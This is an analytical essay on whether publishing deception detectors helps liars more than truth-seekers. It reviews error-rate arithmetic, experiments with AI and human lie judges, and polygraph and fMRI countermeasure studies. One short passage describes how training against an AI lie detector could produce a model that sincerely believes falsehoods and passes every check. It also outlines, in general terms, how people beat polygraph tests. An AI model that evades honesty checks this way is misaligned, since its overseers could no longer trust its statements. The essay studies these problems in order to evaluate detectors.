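# Do Published Deception Detectors Help Deceivers More Than Detectors?

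## What does it mean for a published detector to favor one side?

A deception detector is any test, rule or model that classifies statements, messages, media or people as deceptive or honest. The polygraph is the best-known example. Others include spam filters, programs that look for AI-written text, and the checklists that investigators apply to company accounts. A truth-seeker is anyone who uses a detector to hold truer beliefs, such as a voter, a bank or a police force. A deceiver is a person, organization or AI model that tries to make others believe something false.

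A reader can run a doubtful statement through a published detector to decide whether to believe it. A liar can run the same statement through the detector before anyone else reads it, see what triggered the flag, and rewrite it. Publication here means any disclosure that allows these uses, from a paper describing the method to a program that anyone can download, though some kinds of release reveal much more than others.

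One product can serve both uses. *Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, proposed a tool called rhetoric highlighting. It would underline loaded language, selective quotation and misrepresented sources as a person reads, and a "write mode" would give authors the same warnings about their own drafts. Write mode is meant for honest people who overstate things by accident, but a propagandist could use it too, and cheaply. Forethought estimated that checking an hour's reading, about thirty pages, would cost at least a dollar, and possibly far more with better AI models. Readers would pay that for everything they read, unless a platform ran the check once for all of them. A propagandist only has to check the page he is writing, which at the lowest price would cost about thirty cents for ten rounds of revision.

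Older detectors can also help both sides. *The Polygraph*, a podcast from CREST, a British center for security research, describes repeated testing as a "double-edged sword" because it may help the authorities supervise people but may also teach those people to beat the test.

### The claim and its four premises

The claim under test is that tools trained to increase true belief favor the people who want the truth, even when deceivers can study the tools. Several writers have made similar claims, though most were writing about something slightly different.

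The terms "symmetric weapon" and "asymmetric weapon" come from the blogger Scott Alexander's 2017 Slate Star Codex essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, which argues against the view that facts no longer persuade anybody. An asymmetric weapon is stronger in the good side's hands than in the bad side's. His example is logical debate, since logic done properly can only prove things that are true. Violence, rhetoric and documentary films are symmetric because either side can use them equally well. A tobacco company, for instance, can commission as moving a film as a health agency can. Alexander limited his claim about debate to ideal conditions, in which everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, and he granted that such conditions may never occur. For the real world, he recommended teaching people to tell truth from falsehood so well that an enemy cannot fool them.

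He also expected the enemy to help build better methods of reasoning, because each side in a dispute believes that such methods will prove it right. This applies to people who are sincerely mistaken, but someone who knows that his statement is false has a reason to evade a better method rather than help build it.

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, proposed standards for AI systems that avoid stating falsehoods. They argued that such a system makes a poor tool for a swindler, because it cannot lie to the target and the target can question it further. If people can easily check whether a system meets the standard, using an uncertified one is a warning sign. The argument is a good one about AI speakers, but it does not carry over to detectors, because even a perfectly truthful system can help a liar by identifying which sentence in a letter looks suspicious.

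Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) describes a more measurable version called asymmetric persuasion, meaning how capable an AI is of persuading people of true things compared with how capable it is of persuading them of anything. It also notes that measuring whether a listener changed his mind is easier than measuring whether he changed it toward the truth. A developer who trains on the easier measurement gets a symmetric tool, even if he intended otherwise.

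The closest match is a footnote in Forethought's 2026 essay on how AI could improve or damage public reasoning. Forethought imagined that people browse by default with rhetoric highlighting and software that traces where a claim came from, and that politicians respond with subtler language. It still expected a strongly positive net effect, because provenance is hard to fake and because getting rid of overt rhetoric is a gain even if subtler rhetoric spreads. It called the technology "inherently defence-favoured", but added that it had not explored the area deeply. By contrast, *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) treats advances in AI as a danger to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs.

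Spelled out, the claim needs four premises:

1. The detector's verdicts track the truth, so that it flags deceptive cases more often than honest ones.
2. People heed the verdicts sensibly, giving them about the weight they deserve.
3. Adaptation, meaning any change in deceivers' behavior that the detector causes, does not destroy the tracking.
4. What truth-seekers still gain after adaptation exceeds what deceivers gain from having the detector.

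Many detectors track deception only modestly well. MIT Technology Review cites a 2003 report by the US National Academy of Sciences which found that the polygraph catches liars at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection". Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran twelve studies in which an AI model judged whether people were lying. Its best result was 57.7%, on truths and lies about feelings toward friends. The model, gemini-1.5-flash, is several generations old, so this result is a poor guide to current models' abilities. Training or testing a detector also requires somebody to know which statements are false, a harder problem that better models do not remove. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that where this ground truth is hard to get, developers may build a powerful tool that points people away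 from the truth without anyone noticing.

People can fail to use detectors sensibly by ignoring a good one, or by trusting a bad one that reached them first and then recommends itself. Forethought calls the second outcome trust lock-in. The popular fear that corrections make people cling harder to their errors now has less support. According to Slate Star Codex, researchers who had reported this backfire effect ran a joint study with researchers who had failed to find it, and they found that fact-checking mostly does not backfire.

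### Error rates and base rates

A detector's true positive rate is the share of deceptive cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of honest cases it flags. Either rate alone can mislead readers about how well the detector tracks the truth. Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn’t Enough*, collected 4,800 judgments from eight language models to measure truth-bias, the tendency to judge a statement true whether or not it is. A judge with a strong truth-bias rarely calls a statement false, so it has a low false positive rate but misses most lies.

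How likely a flag is to be correct also depends on the base rate, the share of examined cases that are deceptive. If 2% of 10,000 statements are lies, a detector with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 160 of the 200 lies and 490 of the 9,800 honest statements. Only about 25% of those 650 flags are correct, even before any deceiver has adapted.

If deceivers study the detector and its true positive rate drops to 20%, it flags 40 lies and the same 490 honest statements, so only 7.5% of its flags are right.

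| | Lies flagged | Honest statements flagged | Share of flags that are right | Lies that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation (80% and 5%) | 160 | 490 | 25% | 40 |
| After adaptation (20% and 5%) | 40 | 490 | 7.5% | 160 |
| Adaptation complete (5% and 5%) | 10 | 490 | 2% | 190 |

In the bottom row, a flag carries no information, because lies are as common among flagged statements as among all statements. If deceivers learn to look more honest than honest people do, a flag becomes weak evidence that the speaker is telling the truth.

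In general, with base rate b, true positive rate T and false positive rate F, the share of flags that are right is bT / (bT + (1 − b)F). Odds are easier to work with. The odds that a flagged statement is a lie equal the odds before the test, here 1 to 49, multiplied by T/F. Adaptation in the example cuts T/F from 16 to 4. This does the most damage to a flag's meaning when lies are rare. At a base rate of 50%, the same cut would only lower the share of flags that are right from 94% to 80%.

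Developers most like to advertise overall accuracy, which barely reflects this change. In the example, adaptation reduces the detector's catches by three quarters but lowers its accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.5%. A program that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate.

Whether the weakened detector is still worth using depends on how much harm its mistakes do. Evans and colleagues note that falsehoods do harm when people believe them, and also when people grow so distrustful that they reject true statements. Every false flag adds to the second kind of harm. Before adaptation, the detector benefits truth-seekers if catching one lie is worth more than wrongly doubting about three honest statements. After adaptation, catching one lie has to be worth more than wrongly doubting about twelve. That may easily be true for a bank facing large frauds, but it is much harder to justify for a teacher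 accusing students.

The answer also depends on the baseline. With no detector, all 200 lies pass, so even the weakened public detector helps by catching 40. That is 120 fewer than the same detector would catch if it were kept secret and used on all 10,000 statements. But a secret detector usually protects only the people who own it, and if it covers less than a quarter of the statements, it catches fewer lies than the weakened public one that covers them all. Publication can therefore weaken a detector without leaving people worse off, so the two claims need separate evidence.

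Publication may also change the base rate of lying. Forethought expects most of the benefit of its tools to come from people lying less because lying would make them look bad. In the example, four in five lies get past the detector after adaptation, so deterrence would have to cut the number of lies from 200 to 50 to keep the number that pass at 40.

### The honest speaker's advantage and the liar's rehearsal

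The best general argument for the claim is that honest people have nothing to disguise. They can describe what happened, and the details will agree with the receipts, the other witnesses and their answers to later questions, because all of these come from the same event. A liar has to make the details agree himself, and each further check gives him more to arrange. Evans and colleagues also observe that it is often easier to verify a truth than to find it, so a reader with ordinary means can test claims he could never have worked out alone. But the reader must still know what to check, and a skilled deceiver tries to make the relevant question hard to think of.

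One point against the claim is that the deceiver can test his wording on the detector before he uses it. Suppose a detector flags any given wording of a lie 80% of the time, and each rewording has an independent chance of passing. A liar who tries ten wordings has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of finding at least one that passes, and with twenty wordings the chance is 99%. The truth-seeker sees only the version that passed, not the ones the detector flagged.

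That calculation assumes the wordings pass or fail independently. If the detector reacts to adjectives or sentence length, this is roughly right and rehearsal will beat it. If it compares the claim with a bank record, all twenty wordings fail together, because rewording the claim doesn't change the record. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists arises because they have different cases in mind. Forethought's footnote relies on provenance, which is a hard-to-fake cue, meaning a sign of honesty that is harder for a liar to produce than for someone telling the truth. Interviewers have tried to exploit the same difference by telling people in advance how they will be judged.

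Honest people can rehearse too, and this affects how reliable a flag is. If everyone in the example, liar or not, tries two wordings and sends whichever one passes, the detector flags 64% of lies and only 0.25% of honest statements, so 84% of its flags are right, up from 25%. If only the liars try a second wording, that share falls to 21%. More lies get through in both cases, but when everyone rehearses, a flag is strong evidence of a lie. Publication therefore does most harm where liars rehearse and honest people don't, which is probably the usual situation, since liars have more at stake. The write mode that seemed to help propagandists would instead favor detectors if ordinary writers used it habitually.

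Detectors can change too. Forethought suggests varying its tests of AI systems from time to time, so that nobody can tune a system to one fixed measure. How much this helps depends on whether detectors or deceivers adapt faster. In its 2026 essay, Forethought argued that improvements could build up before deception catches up, because people and institutions adapt at human speed while AI changes their surroundings much faster. But deceivers who write with AI do not adapt at human speed. Forethought acknowledged in *AI for AI for Epistemics* that automation makes these tools depend less on editorial judgment, which responsible people tend to have more of, and more on computing power, which is "more symmetrically available".

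Adaptation can also defeat a detector's purpose while leaving it working perfectly. Evans and colleagues discuss a possible lie detector for AI that would check whether a system's statements match its beliefs. If training rewards a falsehood and penalizes the insincerity that the detector finds, it may produce a system that sincerely believes the falsehood. That system would pass every check and mislead its users as much as before.

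### Three reasons why accuracy falls after publication

A published detector often does worse in later use than in the paper that introduced it, and deceivers are only one of three possible causes of this decline.

The original estimate may have been too high. If a detector's true positive rate was never 80%, a lower rate measured later does not show that it fell from 80%. Developers test on the cases they have, and Evans and colleagues stress how hard it is to make a test set representative of real use. Hired testers may behave differently from ordinary users. When the target is rare, developers also have few examples of it. A fault that occurs once in a thousand inputs takes thousands of inputs to estimate at all.

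Or the material may have changed for reasons unrelated to the detector. Evans and colleagues give the example of an AI system trained to be truthful on scholarly questions about politics, which may fail when the conversation moves to wild arguments on Twitter or to number theory. Even when nobody is trying to fool anyone, people start using new slang, writing software or cameras, and old patterns stop holding.

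Deceivers may instead have adapted. Volkswagen, which Evans and colleagues mention as a parallel, is a clear case of a test causing the behavior that defeated it. Its cars had software that recognized emissions tests and made them run cleanly only while being tested.

Only adaptation bears on whether publishing a detector helps deceivers, and a simple before-and-after comparison cannot isolate it. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory reports a true positive rate of 80%, but the rate is 60% on fresh lies collected before release. A year after release, the detector flags 50% of lies by people who have never heard of it and 20% of lies by people who have studied it. Of the 60-point gap between 80% and 20%, 20 points come from the laboratory's overestimate, 10 from changes in the material, and 30 from adaptation. Someone who compared only the 80% and the 20% would attribute all 60 points to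 adaptation, twice its actual effect.

The comparison requires liars who have not seen the detector, working at the same time and on the same kind of material as liars who have. Such a group can be hard to find in the field, because people learn about a detector even when its owner keeps it secret. A spammer whose messages stop arriving knows that something caught them, and can start changing one word at a time to see what gets through.

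## Do people given a lie detector end up with truer beliefs?

Several experiments have tested whether people use lie detectors sensibly when the liars have never seen the detectors and so could not have adapted to them.

### How well people do unaided

Without help, people are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled studies with 24,483 judges and found an average accuracy of 54%. The judges called 47% of lies and 39% of truths deceptive, so a person's suspicion multiplies the odds that a statement is a lie by only about 1.2.

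People seem to fail at catching lies mainly because the behavioral signs of lying are weak. Hartwig and Bond (2011) made this argument in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* and concluded that making liars and honest people behave more differently would help more than teaching people which signs to look for.

People also tend to believe what they hear. The psychologist Timothy Levine's truth-default theory holds that they do so unless something makes them suspicious, and that this serves them well because most communication is honest. For example, if 2% of statements are lies, someone who believes everything is right 98% of the time, while someone with the error rates of Bond and DePaulo's average judge is right 61% of the time. Laboratory studies usually mix lies and truths equally, which makes trusting people look less accurate than they are when most statements are true.

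Being more suspicious does not fix the problem. Stel and colleagues (2020) found in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* that distrust mainly made people worse at recognizing the truth. Levine doubted their explanation in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* but agreed that distrust makes it harder to judge honest statements correctly.

### An experiment with an optional lie detector

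A detector could help people more than suspicion does if it showed them which statements to doubt. To test this, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) built a detector that was better than people at spotting lies and observed what people did with it (*Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*).

The experimenters first recruited 986 people online to write about their plans for the coming weekend. Each person wrote a true statement, then looked at four other participants' plans and marked the activities they were not going to do themselves. The experimenters picked one of these activities, and the person wrote a false statement claiming to plan it, with a £2 bonus if a later reader believed them. After quality checks, 1,536 statements from 768 people remained.

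The team used the statements to train BERT, an open-source language model from Google, to tell lies from truths. They trained it on four fifths of the statements, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every statement. It was right 67% of the time, catching 81% of the lies but also flagging 47% of the true statements as lies.

Another 2,040 people then acted as judges. Each read one statement, knowing that half the statements in the pool were lies, and earned 50 pence for judging it correctly. An accusation cost the statement's author £2, whether or not the statement was a lie. The experimenters randomly divided the judges into four equal groups. One group had no detector, and another always saw the detector's verdict. A third could buy the verdict for five pence. The fourth got the same offer, but anyone who accepted it received a refund instead of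 the verdict, so the experimenters could see how people who want a detector behave without one.

Judges without a detector accused only 19% of authors. In the group that could buy the detector's verdict, 31% of judges did, and they accused 58% of the authors they judged. Comparing these two rates somewhat overstates the detector's effect, because judges who tried to buy a verdict but got a refund instead accused 28%. Compared with that 28%, seeing the verdict still roughly doubled the accusation rate.

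Whether the judgments also became more accurate depends on which group one looks at. The rates that von Schenk and colleagues reported imply these counts:

| | Lies caught (of 255) | Honest authors accused (of 255) | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 40 | 58 | 46.5% |
| Verdict offered but withheld | 55 | 63 | 48.4% |
| Verdict for sale | 83 | 79 | 50.8% |
| Verdict shown to everyone | 94 | 61 | 56.5% |
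| Detector alone | 206 | 120 | 66.9% |

Judges' beliefs clearly improved when everyone saw the detector's verdict. They caught 54 more lies than the group without a detector and accused only three more honest authors. When judges could buy the verdict, they caught 43 more lies but accused 21 more honest authors, and their overall accuracy was no better than chance. The team's 2023 working paper, *Lie-detection algorithms attract few users but vastly increase accusation rates*, attributes the lack of improvement to the small number of buyers.

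Buyers were right 58% of the time, against 49% for those who got a refund. With about 160 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time. So buyers probably became more accurate, but the evidence that they became more accusing is much stronger. Showing everyone the verdict may not work better than selling it, since the difference in accuracy between those two groups could also be luck.

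Part of the rise in accusations came from the detector's bias. It called 64% of the statements lies when only half were, and buyers who got a "lie" verdict followed it 85% of the time. An equally accurate detector biased toward "true" might have made its buyers more trusting. Judges who saw the verdict without asking for it were more reluctant to accuse, following 87% of the "true" verdicts but only 40% of the "lie" verdicts. If they had followed every verdict, they would have accused 120 honest authors instead of 61, but they would also have caught 112 more liars.

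### Telling users how good the detector is

People might use a detector better if they know how accurate it is. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people statements about accidents, operations and missed deadlines, along with verdicts from a supposed AI lie detector. The team simulated the verdicts, set their accuracy at 54% or 89%, and told participants the figure. Participants saw the confidence level of each verdict, then gave their own judgment on the same scale, from certain lie to certain truth.

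The team measured how often a randomly chosen truth would get a more truthful score than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The good detector scored 0.90 alone, but people who used it scored only 0.76. With the poor detector, people scored 0.57, about the same as the detector itself. They resisted "lie" verdicts most, and the more confident the verdict was, the further they moved away from it. The scale explains some of this, because a verdict at one end leaves room to move only toward the other. But it can't explain why people moved further from more confident "lie" verdicts and not from more confident "true" ones.

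Loconte and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere in which a classifier was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule its judgments.

People may have the opposite problem with a bad detector and trust it too much. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, used transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and only one was telling the truth. Their 545 participants each read five transcripts and guessed who the real person was. They then saw guesses from an AI adviser, GPT-4, and could switch to them. The experimenters chose the transcripts so that the adviser was right on one, two or three of the five. Only half of the participants learned this score before deciding whether to switch.

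Participants who did not know the adviser's score expected it to get about three out of five right, however good it was. They switched to the worst adviser's guess on 22% of transcripts and to the best adviser's on 25%, and the worst adviser lowered their accuracy from about 31% to 26%. Participants who knew the worst adviser's score switched to its guess on only 14% of transcripts, and their accuracy did not fall. The best adviser raised accuracy by about ten points whether or not participants knew its score.

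The drop in switching is good evidence that people respond sensibly to a disclosed score. The evidence that disclosure protected their accuracy is weaker, because the participants who knew the worst adviser's score had by chance started out less accurate, and both groups finished at about 25%. People also underused the best adviser even when they knew how good it was. They ended at 46% accuracy, but would have reached 60% by copying it every time. The score also described the same five transcripts they had in front of them, which is far better information than a real user gets.

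Still, accuracy figures are unusually safe to publish, because they help users decide how much to trust a detector without revealing which words a liar should avoid.

### How good AI lie detection is now

Real detectors that have only a person's words to go on are well under 89% accurate. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, combined results from 3,653 text-based models and found an average accuracy of 74.4% when lies and truths were equally common. Careful manual methods reach about 70%, and the team suspects a ceiling of 70–75% that current research practices are unlikely to raise. Large language models did slightly worse than simple statistical models, although researchers had mostly prompted them for a verdict without training them for the task.

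Even 74% may be too high. Only 12% of the reports used lies and truths that somebody could verify. Testing a model on a different dataset cut accuracy by almost five points on average, and in some studies accuracy fell to chance when the subject changed, for example from opinions to intentions. The most reused dataset compares genuine hotel reviews from TripAdvisor with fake ones that paid workers wrote for researchers, so a model can score well by recognizing where a review came from.

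The review's literature search ended in March 2025, but somewhat newer models have not done better. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) collected 39,200 judgments from four language models, including claude-sonnet-4-6 and deepseek-v4-flash. Overall accuracy was 54.6%, almost exactly what people manage unaided. The study also instructed the models with seven theories of deception and gave them passages from the scientific literature. The passages made no difference to accuracy, and the choice of theory mostly changed how suspicious the models were. The share of statements judged true ranged from 32% to 88% depending on the theory, while accuracy ranged only from 51% to 59%.

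In Markowitz and Levine's 2025 studies, an AI judge biased toward suspicion labeled more than three quarters of the people in cheating interrogations as liars. On one set of interviews with a realistic share of lies, its accuracy fell to 15.9%, while people score over 70%. This was probably because most of those interviewees were honest and the model labeled them as liars anyway.

None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better. But if Hartwig and Bond are right that liars give few signs, a more capable model has little more to find in the same words. Checking what people say against records and other evidence is a more promising use of such a model. Markowitz and Levine note that evidence and confessions are the two best ways to catch a lie, and neither was available in their tests.

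### What honest people pay

The person who consults a detector often loses little when it is wrong. In the weekend-plans experiment, a judge who wrongly accused an honest author missed a 50-pence bonus, while the author lost £2. If half of the statements that buyers read were lies, as in the whole pool, buyers accused about half of the honest authors they judged, compared with 23% for people without a detector.

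Honest people also lose when others dismiss genuine evidence as fake. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) found that people were slightly more inclined to judge online news false than true, and warned that badly designed lessons about AI-generated content could further weaken belief in genuine news. The risk is especially clear with fabricated video, because people detect deepfakes about as well as by guessing, according to *As good as chance*, a review of 56 papers. If people cannot tell real videos from fake ones, becoming more suspicious makes them reject both equally.

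Deceivers can benefit from a public detector without evading it. A company embarrassed by genuine leaked emails can run them through one detector after another until one flags them as fake. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 5% of genuine documents, and their mistakes are independent, the company has about a 40% chance of finding at least one that supports its denial. Readers who see only that result can't know about the others.

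### What a weak detector is good for

A detector that is often wrong can still be useful to someone who knows its error rates. If half of all statements are lies, a statement flagged by the detector from the weekend-plans experiment has a 63% chance of being a lie, and an unflagged one has a 27% chance. A 63% chance is hardly enough to justify an accusation, but both figures are more informative than the 50% a reader would otherwise have to assume.

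At a base rate of 2%, a flagged statement has only a 3.4% chance of being a lie, so a sensible reader would still believe it. The flags are still useful for deciding what to investigate, because the detector would flag about 48% of all statements and those would contain 81% of the lies. A newspaper or an insurer that investigates only flagged statements could catch most of the lies with about half the work, and it need not accuse anyone until it has found independent evidence.

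This works only if the error rates hold for the statements the user is checking. If the detector does no better than chance on a new subject, as happened with some in the studies that Loconte and colleagues reviewed, the 48% of statements it flags will contain only 48% of the lies. A user who relied on the published figures would still think he was catching 81% of them.

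## Does reading about polygraphs and brain scans help people beat them?

Anyone can read about how a polygraph test works. By 2001, websites were selling methods for beating it, and psychologists had already run experiments in which people studied the test before taking it. Those experiments compare informed liars with uninformed ones, so they can directly measure how much knowing about the test helps liars beat it.

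A countermeasure is anything a person does to change a detector's verdict. Whether one can work depends on how the test turns bodily reactions into a verdict, and the two main polygraph tests do this differently.

### The comparison question test

The polygraph records bodily reactions, none of which is unique to lying. Rovner (1986), in *The Accuracy of Physiological Detection of Deception for Subjects With Prior Knowledge*, measured sweating, breathing, blood pressure and blood flow in a finger. All of these can change when a person lies or fears that nobody will believe him.

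A strong reaction to "Did you take that ring?" therefore proves little by itself. The comparison question test, the most common polygraph test in American criminal cases, addresses this by comparing a person's reactions to two kinds of question. The relevant question is the accusation, and the comparison question is about a vaguer wrongdoing, such as whether he took anything that wasn't his before he turned 18. The examiner words the comparison question so that the person will answer no, and assumes that this answer is probably a lie. In one variant, the examiner tells him to lie. In theory, an innocent person reacts more to the comparison question, because his denial of the theft is true and his other denial is doubtful, while a guilty person reacts more to the relevant question.

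Examiners often begin with a demonstration. The person picks a number and denies having picked it, and the examiner then tells them that the machine registered a distinct reaction to the lie. Every participant in Rovner's experiment was told this, so it was presumably untrue for some of them. The purpose is to make guilty people worry more about the relevant questions and innocent people more about the comparison questions.

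Rovner's examiner asked three questions of each type and went through the list three times. A scorer who did not know which men were guilty compared the two reactions in each pair on each of the four measurements, and scored each comparison from −3 to +3. A positive score meant a stronger reaction to the comparison question. The scorer then added up the 36 scores. A total of +6 or more counted as truthful, −6 or less as deceptive, and anything in between as inconclusive. If the result was inconclusive, the examiner could go through the list up to two more times.

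Guilty men who had learned nothing about the test averaged −12.6. To reach +6, a man with that score would have to gain almost 19 points, or about half a point on each of the 36 comparisons. Honts, Amato and Gordon (2001), in *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures Used Against the Comparison Question Test*, point out that someone who suppresses all his reactions, or exaggerates all of them, can at most make the result inconclusive. To pass, he has to reverse the difference between his reactions to the two types of question, so he must know which is which. A published description can teach him to tell them apart. After Rovner's test, 16 of the 24 men who had read an explanation could do so, compared with only two of the 24 who had read nothing.

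### The concealed information test

In a concealed information test, an examiner looks for signs that a person recognizes something only the culprit and the investigators should know. Suppose a killer used a wrench and the police never announced it. The examiner names five possible weapons, including the wrench, and compares the person's reactions to them. The killer should react most strongly to the wrench, while an innocent person will do so only about one time in five, by chance. If the examiner repeats this with four other details of the crime, an innocent person has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of reacting most strongly to the right item every time.

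To beat this test, the killer has to stop the wrench from standing out, either by reacting less to it or by reacting more to the other weapons. An innocent person can't do this because he doesn't know which item matters, so innocent people who read about the method have little opportunity to hurt their own results. Publishing the details of the crime would ruin the test, since innocent people would then recognize the wrench too.

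The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) compared the two tests on people without training in countermeasures. On a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect separation), median accuracy was 0.88 for 13 sets of results from concealed information tests and 0.85 for 37 sets from comparison question tests. This difference could be due to chance.

### Reading about the test, with and without practice

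Rovner recruited 72 men through a newspaper advertisement and had half of them steal a ring from a secretary's desk. All 72 then took a polygraph test and denied the theft, with a $10 bonus for appearing truthful. Before the test, a third of the men waited for 40 minutes. Another third spent that time on a booklet and a tape that explained the theory behind the test, showed what examiners look for and described countermeasures. The remaining third received the same material and took two practice tests, after each of which they could examine their charts and discuss them with an experimenter.

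These are the results if the scorer had to call every man either truthful or deceptive after three rounds of questions:

| | Guilty men flagged (of 12) | Innocent men flagged (of 12) | How much a flag multiplies the odds of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Reading only | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Reading and two practice tests | 8 | 3 | 2.7 |

Reading alone made no difference, but practice made a failed test much weaker evidence of guilt. When the scorer could also call a test inconclusive, 95.5% of the definite verdicts were right in each of the first two groups, compared with 71.4% in the third, which had practiced. No guilty man passed after reading alone, but three of the 12 who had also practiced did.

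Honts and colleagues say that Rovner's experiment found no effect from detailed information about the test and possible countermeasures. That is correct for the men who only read the information, but it leaves out the drop in accuracy among those who also practiced.

The evidence that practice helped the guilty is weaker than it looks in the table. If practice did nothing, a gap as large as three passes against none would occur about one time in five. Guilty men who practiced averaged −5.7, compared with −10.9 for those who only read, but this difference could also be due to chance.

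Practice had a clearer effect on innocent men, who averaged +15.2 after reading alone but +5.6 after reading and practicing. Only one of the 12 innocent men who practiced reported using a countermeasure, so failed attempts to cheat can't explain most of the drop. Rovner had expected that knowing the purpose of the comparison questions might make innocent people react less to them, but the innocent men who only read had this knowledge and still scored well. Perhaps the practice tests made such questions so familiar that they no longer worried the men.

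The experiment also doesn't prove that reading is useless. If one in five guilty readers could beat the test, there would still be a 7% chance that none of Rovner's 12 would.

Honts and Alloway (2007), in *Information Does Not Affect the Validity of a Comparison Question Test*, gave people much longer to study. They divided 40 participants into four groups of ten: guilty, guilty and informed, innocent, and innocent and informed. At a first appointment, the guilty groups committed a mock crime. The informed participants then took home a book that explained the test and possible countermeasures. A week later, everyone took a polygraph test designed to screen for espionage and sabotage, in which the examiner tells people to lie when answering the comparison questions. They then filled in a questionnaire about what they had done and felt during the test.

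The book had no significant effect on the test's validity, and Honts and Alloway concluded that fears about freely available information "seem unfounded". Ten people per group are too few to support such a confident conclusion. If the test caught nine of the ten uninformed guilty people but only six of the ten informed ones, four times as many guilty people would escape, yet the difference would not be statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.30). Even a fall from nine to four would narrowly miss the usual threshold of 0.05.

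Comparing average scores is more sensitive than counting verdicts, but it would not have solved the problem. In Rovner's experiment, the innocent men who practiced scored about 0.85 standard deviations below those who only read. A comparison between two groups of ten would miss an effect of that size more than half the time.

Honts and Alloway also found that people who reported using countermeasures looked less truthful on the test. Guilty people have more reason to try countermeasures, so this pattern could appear even if countermeasures had no effect.

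Many guilty people try countermeasures even without instruction. *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures on the Physiological Detection of Deception* (Honts, Raskin and colleagues, 1988) found that 60% of guilty participants in four mock-crime experiments had done so, most often by relaxing or trying to control their breathing. None of them passed. In the 2001 experiment, with 192 participants, 90% of the guilty ones tried at least one countermeasure, again with no detectable benefit. These people had no specific instruction in how to reverse the difference between their responses to the two types of question, and their own attempts did not reverse it.

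### Coaching

The best evidence that people can beat the polygraph comes from experiments by the psychologist Charles Honts and his collaborators, in which a research assistant coached guilty participants. The coaching was meant to imitate the training a hostile intelligence service might give its agents. In Honts, Raskin and Kircher (1994), *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of Polygraph Tests*, 100 of the 120 participants were guilty, and 80 of those received training in a physical or mental countermeasure. Honts, Devitt and colleagues (1996), in *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test*, trained participants against the concealed information test. They again found lower accuracy, and the physical countermeasure worked better than the mental one.

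Honts and colleagues said in their 2001 summary of this research that about half of the trained people beat the test they took. *A Criticism of Honts' Testimony on Countermeasures*, a discussion on the anti-polygraph campaign site AntiPolygraph.org, mentions a lower figure of about 15%, apparently with computer scoring. This secondhand figure deserves less weight than the published experiments. The National Research Council also found in 2003 that developers had not tested computer scoring widely enough to show it was more accurate than hand scoring.

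The training in these experiments was very short, so coaching may not need to be elaborate. But the difference between coached people and readers comes mostly from separate experiments, with different participants and procedures. Rovner compared reading with reading plus practice directly, and only a quarter of the guilty men who practiced passed. Feedback plausibly matters, since a reader can't learn from a book whether he is doing the exercise correctly, but these experiments don't establish how much of the benefit comes from feedback and how much from clearer instructions.

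One anecdote also suggests that information alone was enough. The psychologist David Lykken, a prominent critic of the polygraph, said he had given information to an Ohio prisoner who used it to help other inmates beat the prison's tests. Lykken's account has no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the inmates would have passed anyway. The prisoner may also have coached them, in which case they had more help than reading alone would provide.

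The National Research Council had reservations about the coaching experiments. Most of the evidence for large effects came from one group of researchers. Studies of mental countermeasures by other researchers had mixed results. All the crimes were mock crimes, and neither the subjects nor the examiners had much at stake. This could bias the results in either direction, because a real spy might train for months but might also face a more experienced interrogator who could get him to confess. Researchers also had not adequately established whether the countermeasures changed the intended bodily reactions, which would help explain why they worked only some of the time.

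Even so, the National Research Council judged in 2003 that there was "reason for concern" about countermeasures, especially when people who posed serious security threats had the motive and resources to learn them. It noted that people can consciously alter every bodily reaction the polygraph measures. It was skeptical of manuals promising almost anyone an excellent chance of passing after a little practice, because it knew of no research supporting this. When it asked federal agencies for classified research on countermeasures, they revealed none.

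Countermeasures may make little difference in employee screening, because the tests may already miss most spies. Spies are so rare that a strict test would wrongly flag hundreds of loyal employees for each spy it caught, so agencies may prefer a lenient one. In a hypothetical example from the National Research Council, a fairly accurate polygraph classifies 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies, so even perfect countermeasures could help only the other two.

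### Brain scans

By 2011, companies were selling lie detection based on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks activity in different parts of the brain. *Lying in the Scanner* (Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2011) tested how countermeasures affected it.

In a concealed information test, participants in a brain scanner saw their own birth date among unfamiliar dates. The scans identified every participant who was concealing knowledge, but detection fell to 33% when participants were trained to link some of the unfamiliar dates with covert actions, which made those dates more meaningful to them. This drop is larger than in most of the polygraph results, but it shows the effect of training, not of reading a description of the scanner.

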